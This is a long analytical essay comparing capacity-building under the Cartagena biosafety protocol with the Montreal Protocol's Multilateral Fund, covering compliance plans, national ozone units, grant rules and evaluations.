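An authority needs a laboratory with trained staff and reference samples to enforce a decision about modified maize. In the fourth reports, 79 percent of countries said they could detect LMOs that might do harm, and 71 percent said they could monitor them. The necessary infrastructure, including laboratories, existed in 77 percent. The regional figures for identifying, assessing and monitoring such organisms ranged from 56 to 68 percent in Africa and from 46 to 62 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean.

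These numbers are surprisingly high for governments so short of money, and the wording of the questions may partly explain them. In 2011 only 24 percent of countries said outright that they could detect and identify LMOs, while another 52 percent said they could "to some extent". The total, 76 percent, is close to the later 79. If the later figure combines both kinds of answer, a country with one trained technician and occasional use of a university's equipment counts the same as one with a national network of laboratories. The share of countries with the necessary infrastructure had not changed since the baseline, and the share able to identify harmful LMOs had dropped by six points.

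In their 2022 summary, the Parties said almost all of them had trained some laboratory staff, and about half of these needed more training. Most had reliable access to a laboratory.

A laboratory is useful only if inspectors send it samples and somebody acts on the results. Some authorities are evidently detecting LMOs that cross borders illegally or by accident. Countries described such movements in their fifth reports but in numerous cases had not shared the information through the Clearing-House, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). A neighbouring country receiving the same seed might therefore never hear about it.

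The same report lists 25 Parties that had not supplied full details of a contact point for such incidents. They include Brazil and Romania, so poverty cannot fully explain the omissions. Thirteen Parties had not provided information on their competent national authority, so exporters have no official address to write to.

National reports are a poor guide to what happens after someone discovers a breach. A country can report that it is able to detect LMOs without reporting whether it has seized a shipment or fined a trader. In 2022, almost two decades after the treaty came into force, the Parties recognised that they needed monitoring and enforcement systems.

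### What the Compliance Committee can do

The Protocol's Compliance Committee, whose members come from five regional groups, works mainly by letter. When a government has not even partly put any measures in place, the Committee asks it for a compliance action plan listing the steps toward a law and a date for each.

In June 2026 the Committee had 18 of these plans under review, and eight other Parties had not submitted the plans it had requested. Ten of these 26 countries are small island states.

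The 18 countries with plans were at very different stages. Kyrgyzstan reported that it had adopted a biosafety law but had not yet published it in the Clearing-House. Burundi, Guinea and Morocco were developing legislation with help from UNEP's lawyers. Guyana, Liberia and the Marshall Islands had only recently sent their plans, and Liberia's included no expected date for enacting a law. Yemen aimed to have a law by the end of 2027, but wrote in its national report that conditions in the country were holding up the work. Lebanon, Samoa and Suriname had not replied to an invitation to talk online.

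Of the eight countries without a plan, Gambia and Somalia now report that measures are partly in place. The other six (the Bahamas, Cabo Verde, Djibouti, Dominica, Kuwait, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines) had ignored so many requests that the Committee said it had "exhausted its means of written communication" and decided to invite them to online meetings instead.

Dominica's case is particularly disappointing because it had earlier proposed Caribbean coordination. By June 2026 it had no compliance plan, had not submitted its fourth or fifth national report, and had not supplied the details of its national authority or its contact for accidental releases.

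The procedure also has a loophole. Somalia stopped meeting the criteria for a plan as soon as it reported partial measures, and the Committee could then only ask it to publish them. Bahrain, the Central African Republic, Chad, Gabon, Paraguay, Solomon Islands and Turkmenistan had also reported partial measures, but had published either none of them or only the framework that UNEP's drafting project helped them write. This does not prove that all seven lack rules. Paraguay grows modified soybeans on a large scale, so its thin record is probably due more to poor record-keeping than to a lack of regulation.

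The Committee has had more success in getting Parties to submit reports. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Decisions adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (2024) records that on 30 October 2024 the Parties formally cautioned Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea for failing to submit national reports. Belize and Libya have since submitted theirs with GEF funding, but Papua New Guinea has not. In all, 119 Parties met the February 2026 deadline for the fifth report, which the Committee called a considerable improvement.

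The Committee admitted that it saw only limited progress on legislation, despite its efforts and some financial support. It explained, convincingly, that a biosafety official can complete a questionnaire and help draft a bill but has no control over whether ministers and parliament adopt it. The Committee therefore encouraged the head of the Convention's secretariat to raise the matter directly with senior members of governments.

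It also recommended that the Parties ask the GEF for money specifically to put laws and other measures in place, the goal the drafting project had dropped.

These findings fed into the fifth review of the Protocol's effectiveness. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *28th Meeting of the CBD Subsidiary Body* (2026) reports that governments agreed a recommendation on the review in Nairobi in August 2026 and sent it to the Parties' meeting in Yerevan in October. On 23 October the Yerevan conference adopted eight decisions under the Cartagena Protocol, as part of a batch that covered compliance and reporting, among other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists risk assessment of LMOs among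 the matters the conference had decided when it closed on 31 October.

Money for new laws may be tight. The GEF has set aside funds in its ninth funding round that could pay for global or regional biosafety projects. But African governments complained in Nairobi that the round had brought a cut of nearly 27 percent from the previous one.

### Kenya, Uganda and Barbados

Kenya, which had one of the larger GEF projects, did much of what the programme's designers hoped for. It enacted a Biosafety Act in 2009 and set up a National Biosafety Authority in 2010, with the power to assess and decide on applications. On paper, Kenya had one of Africa's more complete biosafety systems.

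In November 2012 the Kenyan Cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food. A French study published two months earlier had linked modified maize to tumours in rats. The journal retracted the study the following year, but the ban stayed in place. In December 2019, with the ban still in force, Kenya approved insect-resistant cotton for commercial growing, so its regulatory system was still working. The Cabinet lifted the ban in October 2022, during a severe drought. Opponents went to court within weeks, and judges suspended imports while they considered the case.

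The Authority had a law, staff and real applications throughout, but for ten years Kenya's government kept it from making a large part of the decisions it was supposed to make. More training in risk assessment would not have changed that. A ban can be a legitimate political choice, but under the Protocol a refusal is supposed to rest on a risk assessment. Kenya's experience suggests that it might be worth adding a sixth test of whether ministers let the regulator do its job.

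From the 2000s, researchers in Uganda ran confined field trials of modified crops, including bananas, although the country had no biosafety law. A national biosafety committee oversaw the trials under an older law on scientific research, which was not written for commercial planting. The government drew up a biosafety bill in 2012, and parliament passed it on 4 October 2017. President Yoweri Museveni declined to sign it and sent it back that December, objecting in part that it did not adequately protect traditional seed varieties.

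Uganda's parliament passed a revised bill in November 2018 that held the developers of modified organisms liable for harm even when they were not at fault, which alarmed many of the scientists who had wanted a law. Museveni returned that bill too, in 2019. Uganda had gone further than most countries with a draft by getting one through parliament twice, but it still had no biosafety act. It is not among the Committee's 26 problem cases, presumably because it can report that its measures are partly in place.

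Barbados has had neither institutions like Kenya's nor a public argument like Uganda's. The Parties named it in their December 2022 compliance decision, along with Kyrgyzstan, Morocco and Oman, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. It has since given the Committee an action plan, and in 2024 it took part in an online discussion about progress. By June 2026 the Committee had heard nothing further from Barbados or Oman, and Barbados's fifth national report showed no apparent progress toward adopting legal measures. Of the four countries named in 2022, only Kyrgyzstan had reported a new law, and Morocco was still working on one.

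A biosafety bill is easy to postpone on a small island. It competes with other work for the time of a few government lawyers, and if no company is asking to bring in modified seed, the delay does no visible harm. Foreign help can also be hard to get. Antigua and Barbuda, another Caribbean state with an unfinished action plan, told the Nairobi meeting that it does not qualify for development assistance because it is classed as a high-income country.

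## National ozone units: paying for a permanent government office

Antigua and Barbuda may count as too rich for development assistance, but it still qualifies for ozone funding. So do at least five of the six countries that stopped answering the biosafety Compliance Committee's letters: the Bahamas, Cabo Verde, Djibouti, Dominica, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) lists these five and Antigua and Barbuda as funded low-volume-consuming countries, meaning developing countries that use only small amounts of ozone-depleting substances. The report is by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the expert body that advises the Montreal Protocol's Parties.

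The Multilateral Fund helps pay for a national ozone unit, a small government office, in nearly every developing country. It has funded these units since 1992. UNEP's biosafety project, by contrast, budgeted for a coordinator for eighteen months and left each government to find that person a job afterwards.

### A year in the office

A unit usually belongs to the environment ministry or a national environment agency. In a small country it may consist of one ozone officer and an assistant.

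Much of the unit's work is counting imports. The chemicals it counts today are mostly hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, and the HFCs that have been replacing them. The unit collects figures from importers, import licences and customs records, and looks for discrepancies. If importers bring in 40 tonnes of HCFC-22, a common refrigerant with an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, that adds 40 × 0.055, or 2.2 weighted tonnes, to the country's consumption. The unit compares the year's total with the treaty's ceiling and advises the ministry on how much to let importers bring in the next year.

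The figures go into two annual reports, one for the Ozone Secretariat and one for the Fund. A manual from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, has instructions for both, and forms for a final report on the current grant, a proposal for renewing it, a plan of action and several financial statements. This is a lot of paperwork for an office of two people.

The unit also organises training. In February 2022 Liberia's unit held the last of four courses for refrigeration technicians, according to the Green Cooling Initiative's *Ozone Protection Fund* (2023). That July, 15 people from Liberia and Sierra Leone trained at the Bo Waterside border post to detect ozone-depleting substances and check import documents. The training was part of Liberia's plan for phasing out HCFCs, which has its own funding. The office grant pays for staff who can organise such courses.

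Ozone officers also help to write rules. UNEP's *Planning, Designing and Implementing Policies to Control Ozone Depleting Substances under the Montreal Protocol* (2003), a handbook for them and their colleagues, sets out a range of policies, such as licences, taxes, labels and voluntary pledges. It deliberately contains no model law, on the grounds that a single template might suit few countries. UNEP published the handbook while another of its teams was writing the biosafety toolkit on the assumption that every country would draft a full law.

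Finally, the unit prepares requests for more money, which can be a large job. The Fund normally allows $100,000 to $230,000 for preparing a country's first plan to reduce HFCs. In 2023 the Panel's experts noted that in low-volume countries, the first payment for carrying out such a plan would be about as large as the budget for preparing it.

Pakistan has kept its ozone unit since 1996, when the government set it up in the environment ministry, now the Ministry of Climate Change and Environmental Coordination. According to UNDP Pakistan's *Institutional Strengthening of National Ozone Unit for the Implementation of Montreal Protocol* (2025), the unit develops import policy, helps industries switch to other chemicals and reports the country's data. Pakistan had cut its HCFC consumption by 10 percent by the start of 2015, by 50 percent by 2020, when the treaty required only 35 percent, and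 by 67.5 percent by 2025.

In 2025 Pakistan also ratified the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement that brought HFCs under the treaty. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) credits the project with preparing the documents and holding the consultations that made ratification possible. UNDP manages the unit's grant, so it has an interest in giving the project credit. Still, the unit has worked continuously on one treaty for nearly thirty years, which few of the biosafety offices have done.

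### The grant that pays for it

The grants for running costs are called institutional strengthening. A government applies through UNEP, UNDP, UNIDO or the World Bank, which then manages the money. Each renewal now lasts three years. To renew, the unit fills in one form that combines a final report on the old grant with a request for the next, according to the Multilateral Fund's guide for applicants.

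The Fund's Executive Committee, which oversees its spending, has revised the terms several times. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel lists its main decisions:

| Year | Decision | Minimum per country per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Approved the first grants | – |
| 1996 | Kept rates level, with three years for a first grant and two for each renewal | – |
| 2001 | Raised grants by 30% | – |
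| 2004 | Set a minimum for low-volume countries | $30,000 |
| 2015 | Raised grants by 28% | $42,500 |
| 2022 | Raised grants by 38% and lengthened renewals to three years | $60,000 |

Together, the three increases multiply a grant by about 2.3. Pakistan's current grant is $594,748 for the three years to March 2027, or just under $200,000 a year, so its original rate would have been about $86,000 a year if nothing else changed. US consumer prices also rose by a factor of about 2.3 between 1992 and 2025, so the grants have roughly kept their buying power, although they lost some during the long gaps between increases.

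The funding comes with few conditions. Since 1996 a country has had to report its progress and present a plan for the next period. When the Committee introduced the minimum grant in 2004, it offered the extra money only to countries that had assigned a full-time officer to the unit and had a working licensing system for imports. An outsider can check both requirements fairly easily, and both come close to what a working regulator needs. In 2022 the Committee added performance indicators to the ozone reports. By comparison, the GEF asked countries joining the biosafety drafting project for little more than a promise to ratify.

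By 2026 the Fund had approved about $210 million for institutional strengthening in about 146 countries, around 5 percent of its total approved funding. That averages $1.4 million per country, about ten times what the GEF budgeted for an average country to draft its biosafety framework. But the ozone money was spread over 34 years, so the average country received only about $42,000 a year.

### Networks of ozone officers

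An ozone officer in a small country may be the only person in government who understands the job. UNEP started its OzonAction programme in 1991 to help. In the early 2000s, it moved the programme from a central office to five regional ones and renamed it the Compliance Assistance Programme. Each region has a team that advises governments on policy and helps train customs officers. According to UNEP's *Projects and CAP services*, the programme gives priority to countries that have broken the treaty's limits or risk doing so.

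The regional teams also run networks in which ozone officers meet regularly. The Fund and the Swedish government paid for the networks, and UNEP credits them with strengthening units in more than 114 developing countries. The network for Europe and Central Asia seems to have begun in 2003, since UNEP marked its fourth anniversary in 2007. At the meetings, officers review the treaty's latest decisions and compare experiences with problems such as flammable refrigerants, smuggling and the dumping of obsolete equipment. Sometimes all the networks meet together, as they did for three days in Paris in February 2019 (Comstock 2019, *OzonAction Officers Review Progress on Meeting Montreal Protocol Requirements*).

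Biosafety workshops also gave officials contacts abroad, but ozone officers see the same colleagues year after year. They have a say in the help they get, too. When UNEP wrote a guide for them, ozone units from networks in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe sent suggestions.

The Panel estimates that the Compliance Assistance Programme will need $39.4 million from the Fund for advice and networking from 2027 to 2029. That is almost 90% of the $44.9 million it estimates for institutional strengthening, which pays for the offices themselves.

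### What the evaluators found

An evaluation of the whole Fund reached the Parties in 2012. The evaluators judged institutional strengthening "the most effective non-investment project type", according to slides from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat (2012). Non-investment projects do not pay for new factory equipment, so the comparison is with other activities such as training and public awareness. The evaluators also made the much bigger claim that the grants were fundamental to the Protocol's success, which is hard to test without a control group.

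There is even less evidence on the networks. The Panel describes them as "very cost-effective" but gives no measure of what they achieved for the money. The Executive Committee agreed on terms for an outside evaluation of the Compliance Assistance Programme in December 2023, more than thirty years after OzonAction began, and a preliminary desk study followed a year later. According to the Multilateral Fund's review of the year, *2025* (2025), the Committee also adopted a policy in 2025 that separates evaluation from the Secretariat's routine monitoring and assigns it to a dedicated officer.

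Environment Canada (2007) looked more closely at what happened inside countries by evaluating the department's own projects, concentrating on refrigeration servicing. Donors may spend up to a fifth of their contribution to the Fund on projects they run themselves, and the department carried out 63 of these in 22 countries between 1993 and 2004, worth $7.5 million in total. The evaluators drew on more than 200 documents and interviewed 33 people from developing countries, donor governments, UN agencies and the Fund. They had comments from ozone units in Bolivia, Chile, Cuba, India, Jamaica and Kenya.

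In every country sampled for refrigeration, consumption was below the treaty's limit for 2005, by 33 percent on average. The Canadian courses trained 35 percent more people than planned, and all participants in the sampled projects rated them good or excellent. The evaluators thought that combining equipment with training could be much more effective than training alone, since technicians trained to recover refrigerant need machines to do it.

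The evidence on regulation is weaker. All the countries had adopted controls on ozone-depleting substances, but nobody formally tracked enforcement. The evaluators reasoned that countries were probably enforcing their laws because they had beaten their targets, but consumption could also have fallen because foreign manufacturers gave up CFCs. The evaluators also worked for the department whose programme they were judging, and most of the people they interviewed had given or received the money.

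A funded office also cannot make its ministers act. In April 2026, nearly ten years after the Parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, 19 developing countries had still not ratified it, including Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Guyana and Suriname. These four also have unresolved matters with the biosafety Compliance Committee. But most developing countries had ratified, and ozone offices at least had staff to prepare the papers when a government was ready.

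### What happened when support lapsed

The former communist states of Eastern Europe and Central Asia offer a partial test of whether ozone units can survive without renewed funding from the Multilateral Fund. Most did not qualify for the Fund, so the GEF paid for their ozone work through separate projects that ended.

The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2010) covered 26 projects that had cost the GEF more than $183 million since 1992. The evaluators compared each country's use of the chemicals before and after its project, and compared the results with those of countries helped by the Multilateral Fund. They studied Kazakhstan, Russia, Ukraine and Uzbekistan in detail and drew on ten more field studies.

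They concluded that the phase-out had succeeded and that government capacity to manage and enforce it had been critical, particularly in the countries that had joined the European Union. The results of the grants to industry had lasted fairly well, with 54 of the 71 recipient companies still in business.

Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had each received one round of GEF support for their ozone units. In 2007 the GEF approved $835,000 for a second round, meant to last 30 months. In *Terminal Evaluation of the UNEP/GEF project "Continued Institutional Strengthening Support for CEITs"*, Smirnov (2014) judged the results three years after the money ended. Smirnov, an independent consultant who had also worked on the 2010 evaluation, read the project's records, sent out a questionnaire and visited all four units.

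The second round began two years late in three of the countries and three years late in Azerbaijan. UNEP had changed its form of contract, reorganised its staff, and found unsettled accounts from an Azerbaijani project that finished in 2002. By the time the money came, Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan had only 19 or 20 months left to use it. Smirnov concluded that the delay and the shortened projects had seriously harmed the units' work. An office of two or three people can lose the person who knows how to compile the data during such a gap, which is easy to miss in a donor's accounts because they still show the full grant.

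The four countries cut their combined consumption from 138.1 weighted tonnes in 2009 to 30.35 in 2012, the first year after the project. They were held to the timetable for rich countries, although their economies were closer to those of developing countries. Smirnov credited the stronger units, new laws and the governments' own motivation. There was no similar country without a grant to compare them with, and the total includes unreliable data from Azerbaijan.

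Azerbaijan's trouble came partly from HCFC-141b, a chemical that foam makers often buy premixed with another ingredient. Until 2009 the country had no proper system for tracking these imports, and the government gave its ozone unit too little support to build one. The treaty's Implementation Committee, which reviews countries that may be breaking their obligations, took up the case in 2013. The other three units collected their data and reported on time.

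All four offices were still open when Smirnov visited after the grants ended, but they were weaker. Attendance at meetings of the regional network had fallen sharply because the GEF no longer paid for travel. Many of the portable devices for identifying refrigerants at the border had broken down, and the rest were badly out of date. Some units had lost project documents as staff came and went. Governments eager for economic growth had also cut back inspections of small businesses, which made it harder to know who was using the chemicals.

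The offices also still had some outside support. UNDP was running another GEF project in Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, and UNIDO had one in Azerbaijan. Smirnov urged both agencies to set aside part of those budgets for the ozone units and their travel. Judging by the previous decade, Smirnov thought the poorer countries would find it very difficult to keep a unit working without help from abroad.

The project had aimed to move the units' staff onto the national payroll. Smirnov warned that this would not be enough, because civil service pay in all four countries was too low to keep qualified people. Uzbekistan had found a way to top up salaries from other sources, which Smirnov considered a good example. It may be, but a post that depends on a supplement from a foreign project is only partly a permanent government post. A unit can therefore have a line in the state budget and still lose the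 staff who made it useful.

### Dependence, or a running cost?

The Fund has been renewing its grants for more than three decades, and it is unclear whether governments would keep their ozone offices without them. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel mentions only two countries that once received institutional strengthening and no longer do, Croatia and Romania. Both joined the European Union, which has its own ozone law and expects its members to enforce it. A finance ministry elsewhere has little reason to take over an ozone officer's salary while the Fund is willing to pay it.

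The Fund came close to finding out which governments would keep their ozone units without its grants. In 2009 the Executive Committee limited requests for grant renewal to the end of 2010. In a decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the Parties objected that a cut-off could damage countries' capacity to comply, citing the "heavy workload and future challenges" they faced. In July 2010 the Committee agreed to continue the grants at the same level, and it has raised them twice since.

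The units' work, however, is not finished. In 2007 the Parties agreed to phase out HCFCs faster, and the Kigali Amendment later added HFCs to the chemicals the units track. Developing countries may still use small amounts of HCFCs to service old equipment until 2040, and most have to cut HFCs by 10 percent by 2029 and 30 percent by 2035, so someone has to count these chemicals every year. Most of the benefit goes to the rest of the world, since a small island's refrigerants make almost no difference to the ozone layer above it, and rich Parties promised in the treaty to cover the extra cost. The Ozone Secretariat also needs a new budget every few years, and this is not usually called dependence.

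This is a good argument for continuing to pay. The grants total about $15 million a year for the whole developing world, which is cheap compared with losing the data that the treaty's limits depend on. But the argument does not show that the offices could survive if donors stopped paying, and Central Asia's experience suggests that many would shrink.

Some of the ozone units' work can move onto local budgets. The Canadian evaluators found that training institutes had added good refrigeration practice to their courses, and that some governments had made the training compulsory and paid for it themselves. Technicians can earn a living from what they learn, so there is local demand for the training even without donor interest. Few people in a country have the same reason to pay for an annual report to the Ozone Secretariat.

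## Paying industry to convert and tying grants to results

Ozone offices receive only a small part of the Multilateral Fund's money. Most of the rest has gone toward getting companies to stop making or using ozone-depleting chemicals, for example by buying new equipment for a refrigerator factory or compensating a chemical plant that closes. The Fund therefore had to decide how much to pay each company, and what to do if a government took the money and missed its target.

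### Who controls the money

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to help arrange aid and credit for poorer ones. India and China, large producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, wanted rich countries to pay the full extra cost of complying, and in June 1990 the Parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. According to Kelly's 2004 evaluation for the World Bank, *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, the two countries would join the treaty only if the Fund's first budget was $240 million instead of $160 million.

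An Executive Committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the Fund. It writes the funding rules and approves each plan. It decides by consensus, so neither donors nor recipients can change the rules without the other side's consent. In 2025 the developing members included Argentina, China, Lesotho and Togo, and the developed members included Canada, Italy, Japan and the United States, according to the Multilateral Fund (2025). Some countries have more influence than others. Kelly found that the United States and Japan were at every meeting, along with China or India, while many smaller countries took turns.

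The Parties refill the Fund every three years. The first round was $240 million, and the next four ranged from $440 million to $573 million. The round agreed in 2023 was the largest ever, at just under $1 billion, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*.

Each round starts with a study of what developing countries will need. In *Decision XXXVII/6*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the Parties asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel for the study covering 2027 to 2029. The Panel's latest estimate was between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the Parties agreed on $695 million, a little over half of the lower figure, and only $360 million of that is new money.

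EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the Ozone Secretariat called this support "adequate", but that many delegates said it did not fully reflect what countries would need. The leftover $335 million probably weakened the delegates' case, since donors could ask why the Fund needed a record sum when it had not used all of its previous funding.

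The Multilateral Fund reports that donors had pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and the end of 2025, and that it had paid out $3.90 billion by then. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and completed 86 percent of them. Low-volume-consuming countries, which rarely have factories to convert, received only about 9 percent of the money approved for the 144 countries.

### What counts as an extra cost

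For a factory, the incremental costs that the Fund pays are mainly new equipment and a limited period of higher running costs, minus any savings. To compare projects, the Fund divides the result by the kilograms of the chemical that the factory used each year:

cost-effectiveness = (new equipment + extra running costs − savings) ÷ kilograms phased out

The Committee caps funding for most types of factory. Under the HFC rules it agreed in December 2024, a maker of commercial refrigerators can usually receive up to $16.50 per kilogram, including no more than $5.50 for running costs.

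Suppose a company in the invented country of Tavoria makes 40,000 shop refrigerators a year. Each holds half a kilogram of an HFC, so the company uses 20,000 kilograms a year. It wants to switch to propane, which does little to warm the climate but catches fire easily. The company needs new filling machines, gas detectors, ventilation and safety training, at a total cost of $210,000. Each propane refrigerator also needs parts that cost $4 more, but its refrigerant costs $1.50 less. If the Fund covers one year of running costs, the sum is:

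| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment and safety training | $210,000 |
| Extra parts (40,000 × $4) | + $160,000 |
| Cheaper refrigerant (40,000 × $1.50) | − $60,000 |
| Incremental cost | $310,000 |
| Divided by 20,000 kilograms | $15.50 per kilogram |

The net running costs are $5 per kilogram, so the project is within both limits. If the company also asked for $150,000 to build a second assembly line, the figure would rise to $23. The Fund's reviewers should reject that request because a second line would increase production without helping to replace the HFC.

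Smaller companies find it harder to stay under the limit. A company half this size would save half as much on refrigerant and buy half as many parts, but it would still need a filling machine and gas detectors. If its equipment cost $160,000, its total would be $210,000, or $21 per kilogram. The Committee therefore raises the limit by 32 percent, to $21.78, for refrigeration companies that use 15 tonnes or less, unless a multinational owns all or part of them.

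Workshops that use less than 1.5 tonnes can receive up to $41.25 per kilogram, but only through a joint project that covers every remaining company in their industry. The project's average cost must also stay within a lower cap, and the government must agree not to request more money for that industry.

Many poor countries have no such factories and use HFCs only to repair refrigerators and air conditioners. For those using up to 360 tonnes a year, the Committee replaced the calculation with fixed grants. A country using less than 15 tonnes can receive $135,000 to cut its use by 10 percent, and one using 300 to 360 tonnes can receive $360,000. A country that uses 10 tonnes would cut one tonne, so its grant works out at $135 per kilogram. This is poor value if the aim is only to remove HFCs, but a small country still has to train technicians and customs officers.

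Closing the plants that make the chemicals can cost far less per kilogram. The Fund can compensate owners for lost profits and workers for lost jobs, and pay to dismantle the plant. In one of its largest agreements, the Committee awarded China $150 million over 11 years to close its CFC factories and eliminate 45,000 tonnes of production, according to Kelly. That is about $3.30 per kilogram. A similar agreement with India provided $82 million to eliminate just over 22,000 weighted tonnes, or about $3.70 per kilogram. These agreements are older and cover different chemicals, so the prices are not strictly comparable with the limits for HFCs.

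### From single projects to national agreements

In the 1990s the Fund mostly paid for one project at a time. UNDP, UNIDO and the World Bank looked for companies to convert and brought their proposals to the Committee. From 1995 the target shares of the money were 45 percent for the World Bank, 30 percent for UNDP and 25 percent for UNIDO. Kelly found that the agencies competed for projects, sometimes within the same country, and favoured large companies that were ready to start.

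This approach reduced use of the chemicals at companies that received grants, but gave governments little reason to reduce the national total. A country could convert ten factories with the Fund's help while an eleventh expanded. The treaty's limits apply to whole countries, and by the end of the 1990s they were starting to bind developing countries too.

In 2001 the Committee adopted a new strategy that encouraged governments to plan for a whole industry or country. It also abolished the agencies' shares, which gave governments more freedom to choose which agency to work with. Under a national agreement, the government promises to keep consumption below a ceiling each year, and the Committee approves funding for the whole plan in principle, then pays it in instalments over several years. To receive each later instalment, the country has to report on its progress, and an independent verifier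 usually has to confirm that it met its targets.

Agreements also set a deduction for each kilogram over the ceiling, which the Committee can take from later payments. For example, Tavoria might promise to use no more than 4,000 weighted kilograms of HCFCs in a year, and the verifier might find that it used 4,300. If its agreement sets the deduction at $150 per weighted kilogram, the Committee could deduct 300 × $150, or $45,000, reducing a next tranche of $120,000 to $75,000.

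In this example, Tavoria would lose more than a third of the payment because of about 5.5 tonnes of HCFC-22, which one importer could bring in on a few trucks. The government therefore has a strong reason to watch its importers. But the deduction could also take away money meant for training customs officers, making it harder for Tavoria to meet the next ceiling.

National agreements gave governments more freedom to move money between activities. For countries with many small companies, they also removed the need to calculate the cost of converting each one. But the Fund knew less about what happened in individual projects, a drawback Kelly noted in 2004, only three years into the new system.

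The Fund is now using national plans for HFCs. By October 2026 it had approved the first stage in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). To qualify, a country has to promise at least a 10 percent cut without asking for more money to achieve it.

Paying for verified results works only if the verifier can find the chemicals. China had agreed to close its CFC factories permanently, but air measurements later traced new CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The gas could have come from factories that the authorities did not know about, so the emissions do not show that the factories paid to close had reopened. An inspector who checks licensed factories and official records would miss an unlicensed one.

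### Two outside reviews

Kelly worked for the World Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the Bank's board, not to its managers. The review was one of 26 case studies of global programmes in which the Bank took part. It covered 20 questions about the programme's relevance, results and management, and about the Bank's performance. Kelly's team studied documents, interviewed staff at the Bank and elsewhere, and attended an Executive Committee meeting in April 2003.

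Kelly credited much of the Fund's success to its narrow aim and measurable targets, but criticised it for taking so long to set up checks on its own work. The Fund had no formal system for monitoring and evaluation until 1997 and no permanent evaluation officer until 1999. A Danish consultancy had evaluated the whole programme in 1995, but people involved in the Fund told Kelly that the firm's ties to the agencies made it hard to judge them strictly. Kelly also regretted that the Fund had started without a plan for small companies.

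The evaluation is less convincing when it praises the Bank. It credits the Bank in one place with phasing out 70 percent of the global target with 40 percent of the money, and in another with 85 percent for 45 percent of the money. Either result would be impressive, but the Bank concentrated on large companies in large countries, where each grant could remove the most. The 1995 evaluators allowed for project size and found no significant difference in cost-effectiveness between the Bank, UNDP and UNIDO. The Bank was also slower, taking an average of 26 months from agreement to first payment, compared with 12 for UNDP and 9.5 for UNIDO.

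In 2019 MOPAN, a network of 19 donor governments that assesses the international organisations they fund, reviewed the Fund's work since 2017. The assessors read 64 documents and held 27 interviews with staff at the Fund's secretariat and its four agencies. They also sent a survey to 87 people, mostly government officials, and 36 replied, according to MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020).

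MOPAN was very positive about the Fund. It found that 23 staff in Montreal ran a programme covering almost 150 countries and kept costs down, and that the programme had met, or was on course to meet, nearly all the treaty's targets for developing countries. Some projects were late, but no delay had made a country miss its obligations.

The assessment was more critical of how the Fund evaluated its work. A single officer ran evaluations and reported to the Committee, but the head of the secretariat kept some control over travel and the choice of consultants. The resulting reports described what had happened but seldom explained why, and the assessors found little sign that the Fund used them to design new projects. The Committee's 2025 policy on evaluation should make the officer more independent, but it does not guarantee more probing reports.

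The Fund also measured chemical use better than it measured the strength of institutions. It had no overall targets for its grants to ozone offices or for UNEP's advice to them, and its project proposals included no explicit analysis of whether a government had the capacity to carry out the work. A country could therefore meet its ceiling and receive its next tranche even if its ozone office was too weak to keep imports down later.

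MOPAN's praise may be deserved, but the assessors heard mainly from people who ran the Fund or represented governments, and they lacked the resources to read a representative sample of project files. The report's peer reviewer, Ansgar Eussner, knew the subject well but was not an outsider, having been the Fund's senior evaluation officer in 2003.

### Would industry have converted anyway?

Neither review compared companies that received grants with similar companies that did not, so the Fund may have paid for changes that would have happened without it.

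There are good reasons to suspect that some companies would have converted without payment. Chemical companies in rich countries had developed most of the substitutes by the time many developing countries had to cut their use. Kelly cited an earlier World Bank report which found that many substitutes were fairly easy to find at modest cost, and that no economy depended heavily on the old chemicals. Some companies did convert without help, and the Committee's rules for HFCs include a category for companies that had switched from older chemicals "with their own resources".

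Loans could have covered part of the cost. In 1994 Turkey set up a fund that gave grants to 11 organisations and partial loans to eight. Together they phased out about 1,600 weighted tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, and the loan repayments could pay for other work. Kelly concluded that companies were willing to accept a mix of grants and loans, though many governments would struggle to run such a fund. The Committee decides by consensus, and rich and developing countries could not agree on using loans more widely, so it kept relying on grants.

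How much the grants achieved depends on how long each company would have waited to convert without one. Tavoria's refrigerator factory received $310,000 to stop using 20,000 kilograms of HFC a year. If it would otherwise have switched one year later, the grant prevented the use of 20,000 kilograms, at $15.50 per kilogram. If it would have waited ten years, the grant prevented the use of 200,000 kilograms, at $1.55 each. If it was about to switch anyway, the Fund wasted its money. The standard calculation gives $15.50 in all three cases, so it doesn't show which grants were worthwhile.

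Some people may keep using a harmful product even when a substitute exists. In the 1990s, substitutes for servicing old refrigerators and air conditioners cost more than CFCs, and traders smuggled CFCs into rich countries that had already banned them. After those countries ended production in 1996, China became the world's largest CFC producer. Someone there was apparently still making CFC-11 in the 2010s, long after substitutes had become widely available. Without the grants and the limits that came with them, production could have continued much longer.

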